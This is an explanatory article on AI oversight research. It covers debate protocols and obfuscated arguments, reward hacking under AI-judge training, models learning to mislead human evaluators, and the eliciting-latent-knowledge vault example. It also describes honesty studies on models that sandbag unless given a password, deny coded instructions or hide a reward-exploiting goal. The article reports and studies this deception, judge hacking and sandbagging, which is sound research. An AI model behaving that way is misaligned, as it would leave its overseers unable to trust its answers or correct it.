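Suppose Bob's argument has 1,000 steps, all of which he needs, and exactly one is false. Each step looks plausible by itself. Alice knows the conclusion is false because she has a good argument against it, but the rules require her to challenge one particular step. She can only guess, so she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one. If she picks any other step, the judge checks it, correctly finds nothing wrong, and declares Bob the winner. Even if the judge had time to check 100 steps, they would catch the error only 10%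 of the time.

Bob can build such an argument without knowing where its error is. To defend a false claim F, he picks a statement A that, as far as anyone can tell, is as likely to be true as false. He then claims that A is true and that A implies F. In logic, "A implies F" is false only if A is true and F is false, so exactly one of his two claims is false, and nobody knows which. He defends each claim in the same way, using new statements. After ten rounds, his argument has 1,024 steps, only one of which is false.

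Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes nobody has found. In a slightly adapted version of their example, Bob claims that this number is prime. He argues that it has no prime factor up to some number X, and none between X and the number's square root. Alice can prove that the number isn't prime, so she knows that one of these claims is false, but she can't say which. If she could do this for every X, she could find the smaller factor by repeatedly halving the range it might lie in, and about 1,000 correct answers would be enough.

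Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because Alice might convince the judge that finding factors is much harder than finding a mistake in her proof. The physics questions were more worrying because, as far as they could tell, a debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every one they had studied, and nothing would distinguish it from an honest argument. However, according to a reply in the comments on their post, they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

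### Why not reject every long argument?

A judge could protect herself by rejecting any long argument that she can't check in full, but then she would also reject true conclusions that need long proofs. Suppose Alice has a correct argument with 1,000 steps. Bob can still claim, as Alice did about his argument, that there is a mistake somewhere but he can't find it. If the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be flawless or to have a single false step, and she checks 100 random steps and finds them all correct, her confidence that it is flawless rises from 50% to only about 53%.

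Honest arguments about physics were this long in practice. In one example, the debaters wrote out less than half of the honest argument, which came to about 30 claims. The biggest disagreement over a claim at the end of a branch was between about 100% and 96% confidence, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

Experts often reach an answer by a shorter route that a layperson can't follow. A physicist may recognise from experience that one way of setting up a problem will work and another will get messy. To persuade a judge, she has to replace this intuition with many small steps. The resulting argument may be so unlike her own thinking that she can't easily find an error in it.

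Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if random checks would probably expose a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it would take many errors to overturn the conclusion. For example, if the conclusion of a 1,000-step argument can be false only when at least 200 steps are false, ten random checks of an argument with a false conclusion will find a false step at least 89% of the time. But they believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind. They also expect the problem to affect iterated amplification, because a person can't always tell a good way of splitting a question from one that relies on subquestions the model can't answer.

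### Writing out the whole argument

Alice has to guess only if she can't check all the steps herself. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* therefore requires one debater to write out the entire argument. The other debater goes through it and names a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. If Bob writes out his 1,000 steps and Alice can judge each one, she will find the false one.

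This debate is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem would take, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

The method can also handle questions on which people disagree. Suppose an AI debater reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in that study's methods. If the other debater disputes this estimate, human raters examine the study, and the first debater wins if close to 75% of them find a clear flaw.

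For such questions, the proof assumes that small changes in how people judge individual steps can't greatly change the final answer. It shows that the number of judgements needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but that number may still be too large to be practical. Even when the final probability changes no more than the individual judgements do, the formula in the published protocol requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step.

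A more basic limitation is that somebody has to write out the argument in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument may be far too long to write out, even if an AI system's own reasoning is short. The debaters would then have to leave most of it unwritten and expand only the disputed parts, which brings back the original problem.

### Estimating probabilities instead of finding the error

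Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the argument short by changing who has to find a mistake. The two debaters have different jobs:

1. The *prover* splits the claim into subclaims.
2. The *estimator* gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says that it is too high or too low.
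4. The debaters repeat this for the chosen subclaim, until they reach one that a person can judge.

Suppose Bob, the prover, presents his 1,000 steps, and Alice, the estimator, gives each one a 99.9% probability of being true. That is the right estimate if exactly one step is false and she has no idea which, so her estimates don't commit her to accepting the conclusion. Bob now has to show that one of her estimates is clearly wrong. Her estimate for the false step is badly wrong, but Bob doesn't know which step that is either, so the estimator wins when neither debater can find the error.

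Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can always find probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the true ones, without using much more computation than the prover. Their construction finds these probabilities by repeatedly playing the prover against itself. The guarantee holds on average across questions, and the estimator must adapt its strategy to each prover it faces.

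Now suppose that Alice is the prover and all 1,000 of her steps are true. Bob can still give each step a 99.9% probability of being true. Alice knows that the right figure is 100%, but human judgement is too imprecise to tell 99.9% from 100%, so she loses even though her argument is correct.

The method therefore needs to assume *stability*, meaning that a small change in the probabilities of the subclaims does not make a large difference to the conclusion. An argument that fails if any one of 1,000 steps is false violates this assumption. A programmer could meet it by supplying many overlapping tests, so that her code would still probably be correct even if the estimator had some doubt about each test.

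If an argument is unstable, an honest estimator can still defeat a false conclusion, but true conclusions may lose too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as a loss of usefulness rather than safety. The prover needs only one stable way of splitting the question, and training would reward it for finding it. They also think judges should distrust arguments that depend very precisely on many imprecise judgements. That distrust is reasonable, but some true conclusions may be supported only by such arguments.

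Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) also presented the method in a post, *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Barnes replied that the technical work impressed her but shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts. In the paper's first version, the definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error.

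### How many claims can be wrong?

The same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen have since found a simpler method with stronger guarantees. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), one debater splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The other can dispute a subclaim or win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to errors.

Suppose both sides agree that a statistical assumption is justified if most of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it. An AI system says that 66 do. If the assumption is in fact unjustified, at least 17 of those 66 papers must be wrong or fail to support it, so checking one of them at random exposes the false claim at least a quarter of the time. If the system instead says that 50 do, a single bad paper could overturn the majority, and a random check might find it only one time in 50. The rules therefore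 don't allow this argument, even if the assumption is justified.

If each paper's correctness is also in dispute, the debaters can split that question in the same way. With three levels and a one-in-four chance of choosing a false claim at each level, a single debate has at least a 1-in-64 chance of exposing the error. About 190 debates would give a 95% chance of finding it. Checking everything would mean judging 99³, or about 970,000, claims.

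This guarantee holds for each question, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Honesty is also the best strategy whatever the other side does, which should make training easier. But Li and colleagues also prove that a method that can learn about human judgement only by asking for verdicts can't do fundamentally better than theirs on the same problem. To handle less stable arguments, researchers would have to know more about how human judgements relate to each other.

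### How much does the judge have to read?

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how much of a debate the judge has to read. They define a problem's *debate query complexity* as the fewest bits of the question and debate combined that a judge can read and still be sure of the right answer.

Suppose a calculation consists of *s* simple logical operations on two bits each. One debater writes down the result of every operation, and the other either accepts them all or names one that is wrong. The judge reads which operation the second debater named, then the result and the two values that went into it. This takes at most

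log₂ *s* + 3

bits. For a calculation with about a million operations, that is 23 bits. If the answer depends on every one of *n* bits in the question, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits, so there is little room for improvement.

More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that for any problem debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read at most a number of bits proportional to log *n*. But they assume that the debaters are all-powerful, and they don't limit how much the debaters write. If Alice knew which of Bob's 1,000 steps was false, she would need only ten bits to name it. In an obfuscated debate she doesn't know, and reducing how much the judge reads doesn't help her find out. Reading a bit is also much simpler than judging, say, whether a study is flawed.

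### Learning what the judge will accept

These results concern debaters who already know how the judge would rule on any argument. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn this from experience. In each round, the debaters face a new question. One proposes an answer, both argue, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters never see the correct answer, and the researchers count how often the proposed answer is wrong.

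In some cases constructed by Lechner and colleagues, opposing debaters never learn to answer correctly, while cooperating debaters do so after a fixed number of mistakes. A debater who only wants to win may have no reason to make the arguments whose verdicts would teach both debaters the most. Competition can therefore bring out the truth when debaters know the judge's standards but fail to do so while they are still learning them.

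Wrong verdicts can also cause a disproportionate number of mistakes. For any fixed number *d* above one, there are problems on which the best learner makes at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but *k* wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to *d* × *k*. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, a few wrong labels cause about the same number of mistakes, plus a smaller term. These problems are worst cases built for a proof, and Lechner and colleagues don't show how common they are in practice. They are still a reason not to assume that a judge who is wrong 1% of the time will produce a model that is wrong 1% of the time.

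### Models that work together to settle a dispute

Cooperation has also done well in an experiment. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two AI models start with different answers to a question. In each turn, both models look for the *crux*, the specific premise or step they disagree about. They discuss it, and each decides whether to keep its answer or adopt the other's. The discussion ends when they agree or run out of turns, and a weaker model then reads it and chooses an answer.

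For the melting ice cube, the crux might be whether the floating cube weighs as much as the water it displaces. A judge who couldn't follow two long explanations of buoyancy might be able to check this one point.

Jiang and colleagues used difficult questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and considered only disputes in which one of the models had started with the right answer. On average, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with a standard debate, in which the models had to keep defending their first answers. The largest gain in any condition was 27.5 points. But choosing between the two models' first answers at random would have given 50%, so the standard debates didn't help the judges, and the new method was about 12 points better than chance.

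The models can also agree on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call the *agreement trap*. Their analysis assumes that the judge nearly always accepts an answer on which both models agree. Suppose that in 100 debates, the models agree on the right answer in 60, agree on a wrong one in 30, and fail to agree in 10. A judge who guesses in the last ten will be right about 65 times, and one who gets all ten right will be right only 70 times. Accuracy then depends mostly on the models, not the judge.

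The experiment also leaves out questions on which both models start with the same wrong answer. There may be many of these, since different companies' models often share errors, and they give the method no dispute to work with.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason in good faith. Obfuscated arguments are then much less of a threat, because a model that knows its conclusion is false will say so instead of defending it with 1,000 plausible steps. But an evaluator who doesn't know whether the models are honest can't rely on that assumption. Jiang and colleagues consider their method and debate similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model, though a debate at least includes an opponent whose job is to object.

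## Training a model on the assisted evaluator's verdicts

Most experiments so far measured how well an evaluator judges answers from a model not trained to win her approval. If developers use her verdicts as the reward in training, the wrong answers she approves become more common.

Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly 30% of the time, makes an ordinary mistake 69% of the time, and 1% of the time gives a wrong answer in an authoritative style that always fools the evaluator. She approves 90% of the right answers and 10% of the ordinary mistakes. In each round, developers train the next model to give each kind of answer as often as it appears among the approved answers.

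| Rounds of training | Right answers | Wrong answers in the authoritative style | Answers she approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% | 35% |
| 3 | 95% | 4% | 90% |
| 20 | 78% | 22% | 92% |
| 40 | 31% | 69% | 97% |

Accuracy rises at first because the evaluator is good at rejecting ordinary mistakes. Once these are gone, the model can gain more approval only by replacing right answers, which she sometimes rejects, with answers in the style she never rejects. Before training, she approved 11% of the wrong answers. After 40 rounds, she approves practically all of them, although she still judges the same way. Developers who saw only the last column would think the model was still improving.

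A model is *reward hacking* when it gets more reward by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task better. Judge hacking is one form of this. AI help for the evaluator can prevent reward hacking only if it also works on the wrong answers the model learns to give during training.

### People without AI help

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in people who judged answers without AI help. They used two tasks:

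- **Stories.** A model chose between two answers to a question about a QuALITY story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the story.
- **Programs.** A model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on tests of their own.

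Training on live human verdicts would have been too slow, so the researchers used automatic substitutes. For the stories, they trained one reward model on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

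The table compares people's judgements of answers from before and after training. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | People's error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
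| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely improved. People tried at least as hard after the models were trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's.

Before training, the story model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to reject because it contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so people relied more on their tests, and wrong programs now often passed those tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the official ones. The original model's program passed 58% of the official tests but had a mistake that was easy to find.

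When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for real correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than training itself, were responsible.

### A flaw in the experiment

The rewards were more flawed than readers of the paper would have known. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the story task never saw the story, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right. The model in training saw only the beginning of the story, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question, so it had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

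Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but used a newer language model, gave both models the full story, and had the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

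They did not repeat the human study or the training with the specific reward model. In the programming task, they found that the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the model's programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was intentional, because real evaluators often can't check a long text either.

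The original result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which developers normally let the model read the question's source. It is better evidence about questions whose answers neither the model nor the reward model can work out. Training on such questions can still make the model more persuasive, and it may then also mislead people who have the source.

### Adding an opponent during training

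One way to improve the reward is to train models to write solutions that a weaker model can check. Kirchner and colleagues did this in 2024 with *prover-verifier games*, repeatedly training a prover to write solutions that a small verifier could evaluate. Elasky and colleagues point out that these games optimise for how easy the reasoning is to follow, not for whether the conclusion is true. The games are most useful when writing a solution clearly makes its errors visible, as in much of mathematics.

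In debate, a model trains against an opponent. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to debate questions about QuALITY stories against themselves, and judges became more accurate. But the researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, and half the time it was the wrong one. The experiment could therefore show whether training makes debates more informative, but not whether it makes a model's own answers more accurate.

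Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested this directly in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. It could solve about 67% of the test problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that accuracy and soon exceeded it.

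Kenton and colleagues compared three sources of reward:

- **Judge alone.** The model writes a solution, and the judge decides whether the final answer is right.
- **Debate.** A critic argues against the solution before the judge decides. The same model learns both roles. The judge votes eight times, so if six votes accept the solution, the solver gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.
- **Answer key.** The model gets its reward for correct final answers, which shows roughly what training could achieve with perfect verdicts.

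Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate, and 77.3% with the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key.

What happened after the peak matters more than these two points. With the judge alone, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, as in the worked example, but with debate, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. Developers who have no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that does no harm if they train too long.

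Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments into its solutions written as if by the judge or an opponent. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of solutions contained such comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the model did not learn to insert these comments, though it still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

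Some of debate's advantage may come from slower training. To keep the two roles stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Both changes could delay reward hacking even without debate. The difference between the two peaks is also less certain than it looks, because the statistics treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

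### The critic learns to exploit the judge too

The critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely did later, because its reward depended only on the judge rejecting the solution. It pointed out some real gaps but also quibbled about the wording of the problem. When the prompt explicitly told it to argue against the solution, it ended up behaving the same way.

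These results also depended on a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words per critique. In early experiments without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. However, 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, argue that the critic does not have to be honest. Developers discard it after training and keep only the solver's first answer, so they want the solver to face the strongest possible attack. But the attack still has to be stronger when the solution is wrong. In the early experiments without a word limit, it evidently wasn't, because the solver's accuracy collapsed.

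Wells and colleagues (2026) showed that a solver can improve even while the judge gets worse. They trained a solver and a critic on mathematics, with a weaker AI as the judge. The critic learned to condemn solutions in harsh language whether or not they were right, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones, but the solver's accuracy kept rising. In one format, the critic first called the solution correct and then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

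A critic can make a judge less accurate and still improve training, because training depends on which answers get more reward than others. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and a harsh critic lowers these figures to 30% and 5%. If half of the answers are right, the judge's accuracy falls from 75% to 62.5%. But right answers now get six times as much reward as wrong ones on average, up from about twice as much. If the critic lowered both figures to zero, the solver would learn nothing.

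Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the two experiments to the problems each one used. Wells and colleagues used an easier set, which their model could mostly solve before training. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the length of the model's reasoning.

### Does the critic have to be trained?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in 2026 without training any model. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. The group then imitated training by selecting the solutions that a weaker judge scored highest and the critiques that lowered the judge's score most.

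Selecting solutions more strongly by the judge's score alone raised accuracy by about 20 points on visual puzzles but lowered it on programming problems. With a critic added, stronger selection raised accuracy on programming problems too. Selecting the most damaging critiques brought no significant further improvement, so an ordinary critic seemed to be enough.

In early experiments by Kenton and colleagues, however, critics that did not learn alongside the solver did not help. This is probably because selection picks the best of a few dozen existing solutions to one question, whereas a model in training can discover a trick on one question and use it on all the others. Kenton and colleagues also found that a model's skill at pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than its skill at mathematics did. They suggest that a judge has the same weaknesses on every question, while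 mathematical skills are more specific.

The table compares what changed and what stayed fixed in each experiment.

| Experiment | Task | What changed | What stayed fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Stories | Debaters | The answers they had to defend | Judges more accurate |
| Wells and colleagues | Easier mathematics | Solver and critic | Judge | Solver more accurate, judge less |
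| Kenton and colleagues | Harder mathematics | Solver and critic | Judge, length of critiques | Solver more accurate, judge stable for longer |
| Arcadia Alignment | Programs, proofs, puzzles | Choice of solutions and critiques | All models | Critic usually helped, selecting critiques did not |

### A safety argument based on debate

In 2025, Buhl and colleagues sketched a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Theirs aims to show that debate training helps produce an honest model. According to Elasky and colleagues, the argument depends on debate supplying a reward that developers can trust, and on further assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments. We can set it out as four premises and compare each with the experiments.

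**The game must reward honesty**, so that a debater who plays as well as possible does best by being honest. The experiments with a critic support this for mathematics, programs and puzzles, where a critic can often point to a specific error. They provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments, in which neither side can find the error. Prover-estimator debate is meant to deal with those, but none of these experiments used it to train a model.

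The judge can also limit how much a model is rewarded for honesty. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train a critic, rewarding it whenever the judge reached the correct verdict. The critic learned slowly, although the same model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when the researchers rewarded it for that directly. Apparently, it could recognise a right solution more easily than it could convince the judge that the solution was right.

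**Training reaches the game's equilibrium.** At an equilibrium, neither debater can do better by changing only its own strategy. A theorem about perfect play doesn't help if training stops at mediocre play or cycles, with each debater returning to old tricks that the other can no longer counter.

Kenton and colleagues looked for this by pairing solvers with critics from slightly earlier and later in training. After about 40% of training, neither side was still clearly improving against the other, and there was no clear sign of cycles. This shows that play had settled, though possibly on strategies well short of the best. Accuracy levelled off below the level reached with the answer key, and the researchers don't know why.

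Training has to explore enough, because it can reinforce only what a model tries. If the solver never attempts an honest answer to some kind of question, or the critic never attacks a certain kind of lie, rewards can't correct this.

Kenton and colleagues tested training on a solver instructed to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the solver's accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. This was a mild test because a model that follows such an instruction imperfectly will sometimes give a right answer, which training can then reward. A model that had learned to withhold right answers consistently would be harder to correct, and the researchers left that test for later work. The two debaters might also cooperate to fool the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton assume that training starts with models that don't do this.

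**Rare errors are tolerable.** Even good training leaves some errors, so the model must be used only where they do limited damage. Suppose a million patients each ask the model one question about drugs, and one answer in 10,000 is dangerous. About 100 patients get dangerous advice, or about ten if pharmacists catch 90% of these cases. The same error rate could be unacceptable if a single wrong answer, such as a false assurance that a new AI system is safe, could cause irreversible harm.

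None of these experiments tests this premise, because they measure average accuracy on problems where mistakes have no consequences. An average can't show whether a model's errors are random or concentrated on the questions where they matter most.

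## Claims that no evaluator can check, with or without help

An evaluator still has to recognise a supporting quotation or a real flaw, however much help she gets. As AI systems' knowledge grows, even a well-assisted evaluator may be unable to check some of their claims. Evans and colleagues compare the extreme case to a hunter-gatherer judging whether birds evolved from dinosaurs.

Claims that no evaluator can check create a dilemma. If evaluators penalise every claim they can't verify, the system learns not to make such claims, and people lose any true information that only the system has. If evaluators accept these claims, the system can lie about anything they can't check.

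Suppose a system makes 100 claims that nobody can check, and 90 of them are true. Penalising them all would lose 90 truths to keep out ten falsehoods. Accepting them all would let through only ten falsehoods at first, but training would then no longer favour true claims over false ones, so the share of falsehoods could grow. If another part of the reward, such as a bonus for sales, favoured a falsehood, the evaluators' judgments would not counteract it.

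### Accepting only hedged claims

A possible compromise is to accept an unverifiable claim only if the system expresses uncertainty about it. This works poorly if the system adds "probably" to everything. Suppose it assigns a probability of 99% to 60 claims and 50% to another 40, and these probabilities are accurate. If it labels all 100 claims "probably", a user learns only that about 79% of them are true. If it reports the probabilities instead, she can rely on the 60 and ignore the rest.

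Evaluators can check the probabilities a system gives its claims by testing whether claims rated at 90% turn out to be true about 90% of the time, but only for claims whose truth they eventually learn. A system could pass this test and still give 99% to a false claim that nobody can check.

Vague hedges can also make a misleading statement literally true. "Some evidence suggests that Paxlovid does not interact with verapamil" could be true even if much better evidence suggests the opposite. Hedging is useful when an honest system would otherwise sound too confident, but with a dishonest system, the evaluator faces the same dilemma about the stated probability.

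### Why a claim resists checking

How many claims the dilemma affects depends on what makes them hard to check, since some obstacles are easier to remove than others.

Some claims take too much work to check. An evaluator knows how to add up a million numbers, but she doesn't have the time. Splitting the question, checking random parts and holding a debate can all help, because she can judge each part she looks at. These methods have trouble with obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that nobody can locate.

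Other claims take expertise to check. A critique can help if it points to something a layperson can see for herself, such as the fact that "/safedir-old" starts with "/safedir". Sources and explanations can help in the same way. But if an expert's judgement rests on years of experience that she can't put into words, a layperson may be able to judge it only by the expert's record on questions with known answers.

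Sometimes the evaluator can't see the evidence for a claim. If the AI system has a document that the evaluator hasn't seen, verified quotations and debate can bring out the important parts. But if only the AI saw how a coin landed, debate can't help the evaluator check the result. Evaluators can eventually score forecasts, but a city choosing between a tram line and a bus line can't wait 30 years to find out which is cheaper.

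Evaluators may also lack an agreed standard for a right answer. If an AI system claims that the tram would make the city more beautiful, more evidence may not settle the matter. Evaluators could replace this with a claim they can test, such as that most residents would prefer the tram's design, and use any of the usual help to check it. But the new claim means something different, and penalising the original would mostly enforce the evaluators' own taste. Evans and colleagues worry that an official way of judging truth could become a tool for propaganda or censorship, or could stop opinion from changing. They therefore want AI systems to be free to propose unconventional theories, as long as the systems remain truthful.

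Finally, some claims are about the system itself, such as why it gave an answer or whether it has a hidden goal. Evaluators usually have no document to quote, and follow-up questions provide only indirect evidence. A reliable way to find out what information the system has would help most. It would also help with claims about the outside world when the system has information that its evaluators lack.

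### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, study this problem with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. The system controls a vault full of equipment too complicated for people to operate. It chooses its actions in three steps:

1. A model called the predictor receives the camera footage so far and a possible plan of action. It predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out the plan.
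2. A second model, trained on people's ratings of such videos, estimates how good the predicted video would look to them.
3. The system searches for plans whose videos get high ratings, and carries out the best one it finds.

People will give a high rating to a plan that keeps the diamond safe, but also to one that lets a thief take the diamond and makes the camera show a picture of it. They can't tell the two videos apart, and the plans are too complicated for them to follow.

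However, the predictor must have accounted for the tampering somewhere in its calculations to predict that the camera would show a diamond after the theft. Christiano and colleagues call this information *latent knowledge* and want to train the model to report it.

They first consider adding a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" Developers would train it on cases that people can judge with confidence. For example, a weak AI could run the vault, so that people would understand everything it did and notice any tampering.

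This training could produce either of two reporters:

- The *direct translator* puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and says whether that is inside the vault.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the plan, and gives that answer.

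| What happens | Camera shows the diamond? | Case used in training? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | "It is there" | "It is there" |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | Yes | "It is gone" | "It is gone" |
| A thief takes it after visibly putting a photo of it in front of the camera | Yes | Yes | "It is gone" | "It is gone" |
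| A thief takes it after tampering that no person can detect | Yes | No | "It is gone" | "It is there" |

The two reporters give the same answers in every training case, so they get the same score. Christiano and colleagues do not claim to know which one training would produce. But if people mislabel some of the training data, the human simulator scores higher. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and undetected tampering fools them in ten. The direct translator matches only the other 990 labels, while the human simulator matches all 1,000.

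A human simulator would be useless as a second opinion because its answers match what the evaluator already believes. If developers relied on those answers to choose plans, the system would again get high ratings for tampering that people can't detect.

### Why better help does not solve the problem

Suppose the developers install a second camera that watches the first. People can now recognise some tampering that used to fool them, and the developers add these cases to the training data. The old human simulator gets these cases wrong and is penalised, but a reporter that predicts what a person with two cameras would believe gets them all right.

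The same could happen if an evaluator had help from an AI critic, a debate or many copies of an assistant. A reporter could learn to predict what the assisted evaluator would conclude. It would then give her correct conclusions, but also her mistaken ones when the tampering fools both her and her assistants.

Better help is still valuable because it leaves fewer plans that can fool her. But the remaining plans may matter even if they are few, because the system searches for plans that get high ratings. In the dispute over 1,024 numbers, one smudged number was enough for Bob because he could steer the debate towards it.

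Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to improve the training data and argue that none solves the problem. They also try to make training favour the direct translator when the two reporters score equally, but conclude that the methods they considered are not enough. They favour having many independent sensors but don't want to depend on them, because sensors may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated plan and people would have to keep adding more to protect the diamond from their own security system.

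### Objections to the example

The predictor might not know where the diamond is, although *core assumptions of elk* lists this knowledge as an assumption of the problem. A predictor could predict that the camera will show a recording without tracking what happens to the diamond behind it. No reporter could then give the diamond's location, but a direct translator could still report that the video doesn't show the real room, which would be enough to reject the plan.

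The example is also highly simplified. Christiano and colleagues assume that both the predictor and the human reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. They agree that real models will be messier, but they doubt that a messier model would be easier to train to be honest. They also want a training method that works even in the worst case, so it should work in a simple case that could occur.

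Not everyone will accept that standard, because the example shows that training could produce a human simulator, not that it is likely to. Christiano and colleagues themselves think direct translation may plausibly be the most natural way for the reporter to answer, since the predictor has already computed what is going on. A developer might therefore reasonably want to see how real models behave before deciding how much the example matters.

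Even a perfect solution would only make the system honest, so evaluators would still need some evidence that the predictor is right about the diamond.

### Does honesty carry over to other questions?

Researchers can test whether honesty carries over by using models that know something but don't say it. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, did this at Anthropic with five kinds of dishonest behaviour:

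- Claude Sonnet 3.7 gives wrong answers when a question suggests that the user wants to cause harm, although it answers the same question correctly when the wording is neutral.
- The same model lies when its instructions give it a role that encourages lying.
- A specially trained model does mathematics badly unless the prompt contains a password.
- Another follows instructions written in a simple code but denies knowing about them.
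- A third has learned to exploit the biases of the reward models that score it, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong, and hides this goal when asked.

In real cases of this kind, evaluators couldn't label the model's answers as honest or dishonest, so the researchers ruled out training on labelled examples from the five settings. They could only use unrelated material and see whether the effect carried over.

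The best training method used examples in which a user encourages the model to deceive and the model answers honestly. It raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts that encourage honesty raised it to 65%. Honesty therefore carried over to some extent, but even with both, about a third of the answers were dishonest.

The false answers may not all have been lies. The researchers had the model with the password write the user's next message after its own solution. The imagined user called 77% of the wrong solutions wrong, but also 40% of the correct ones, so this is only moderate evidence that the model knew which solutions were false.

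The researchers also knew the truth in every setting, which allowed them to measure honesty. The coded instructions come closest to the vault, because someone who can't read the code can't tell from the conversation whether the model's denial is true. But people wrote the instructions and could read them, so the experiment can't show whether a model would be equally honest about something that no person knows.

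Lie detection was harder to improve. Wang and colleagues measured it by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Asking the model whether its own statements were truthful scored 0.82 on average, and asking a version with honesty training raised this to 0.88.

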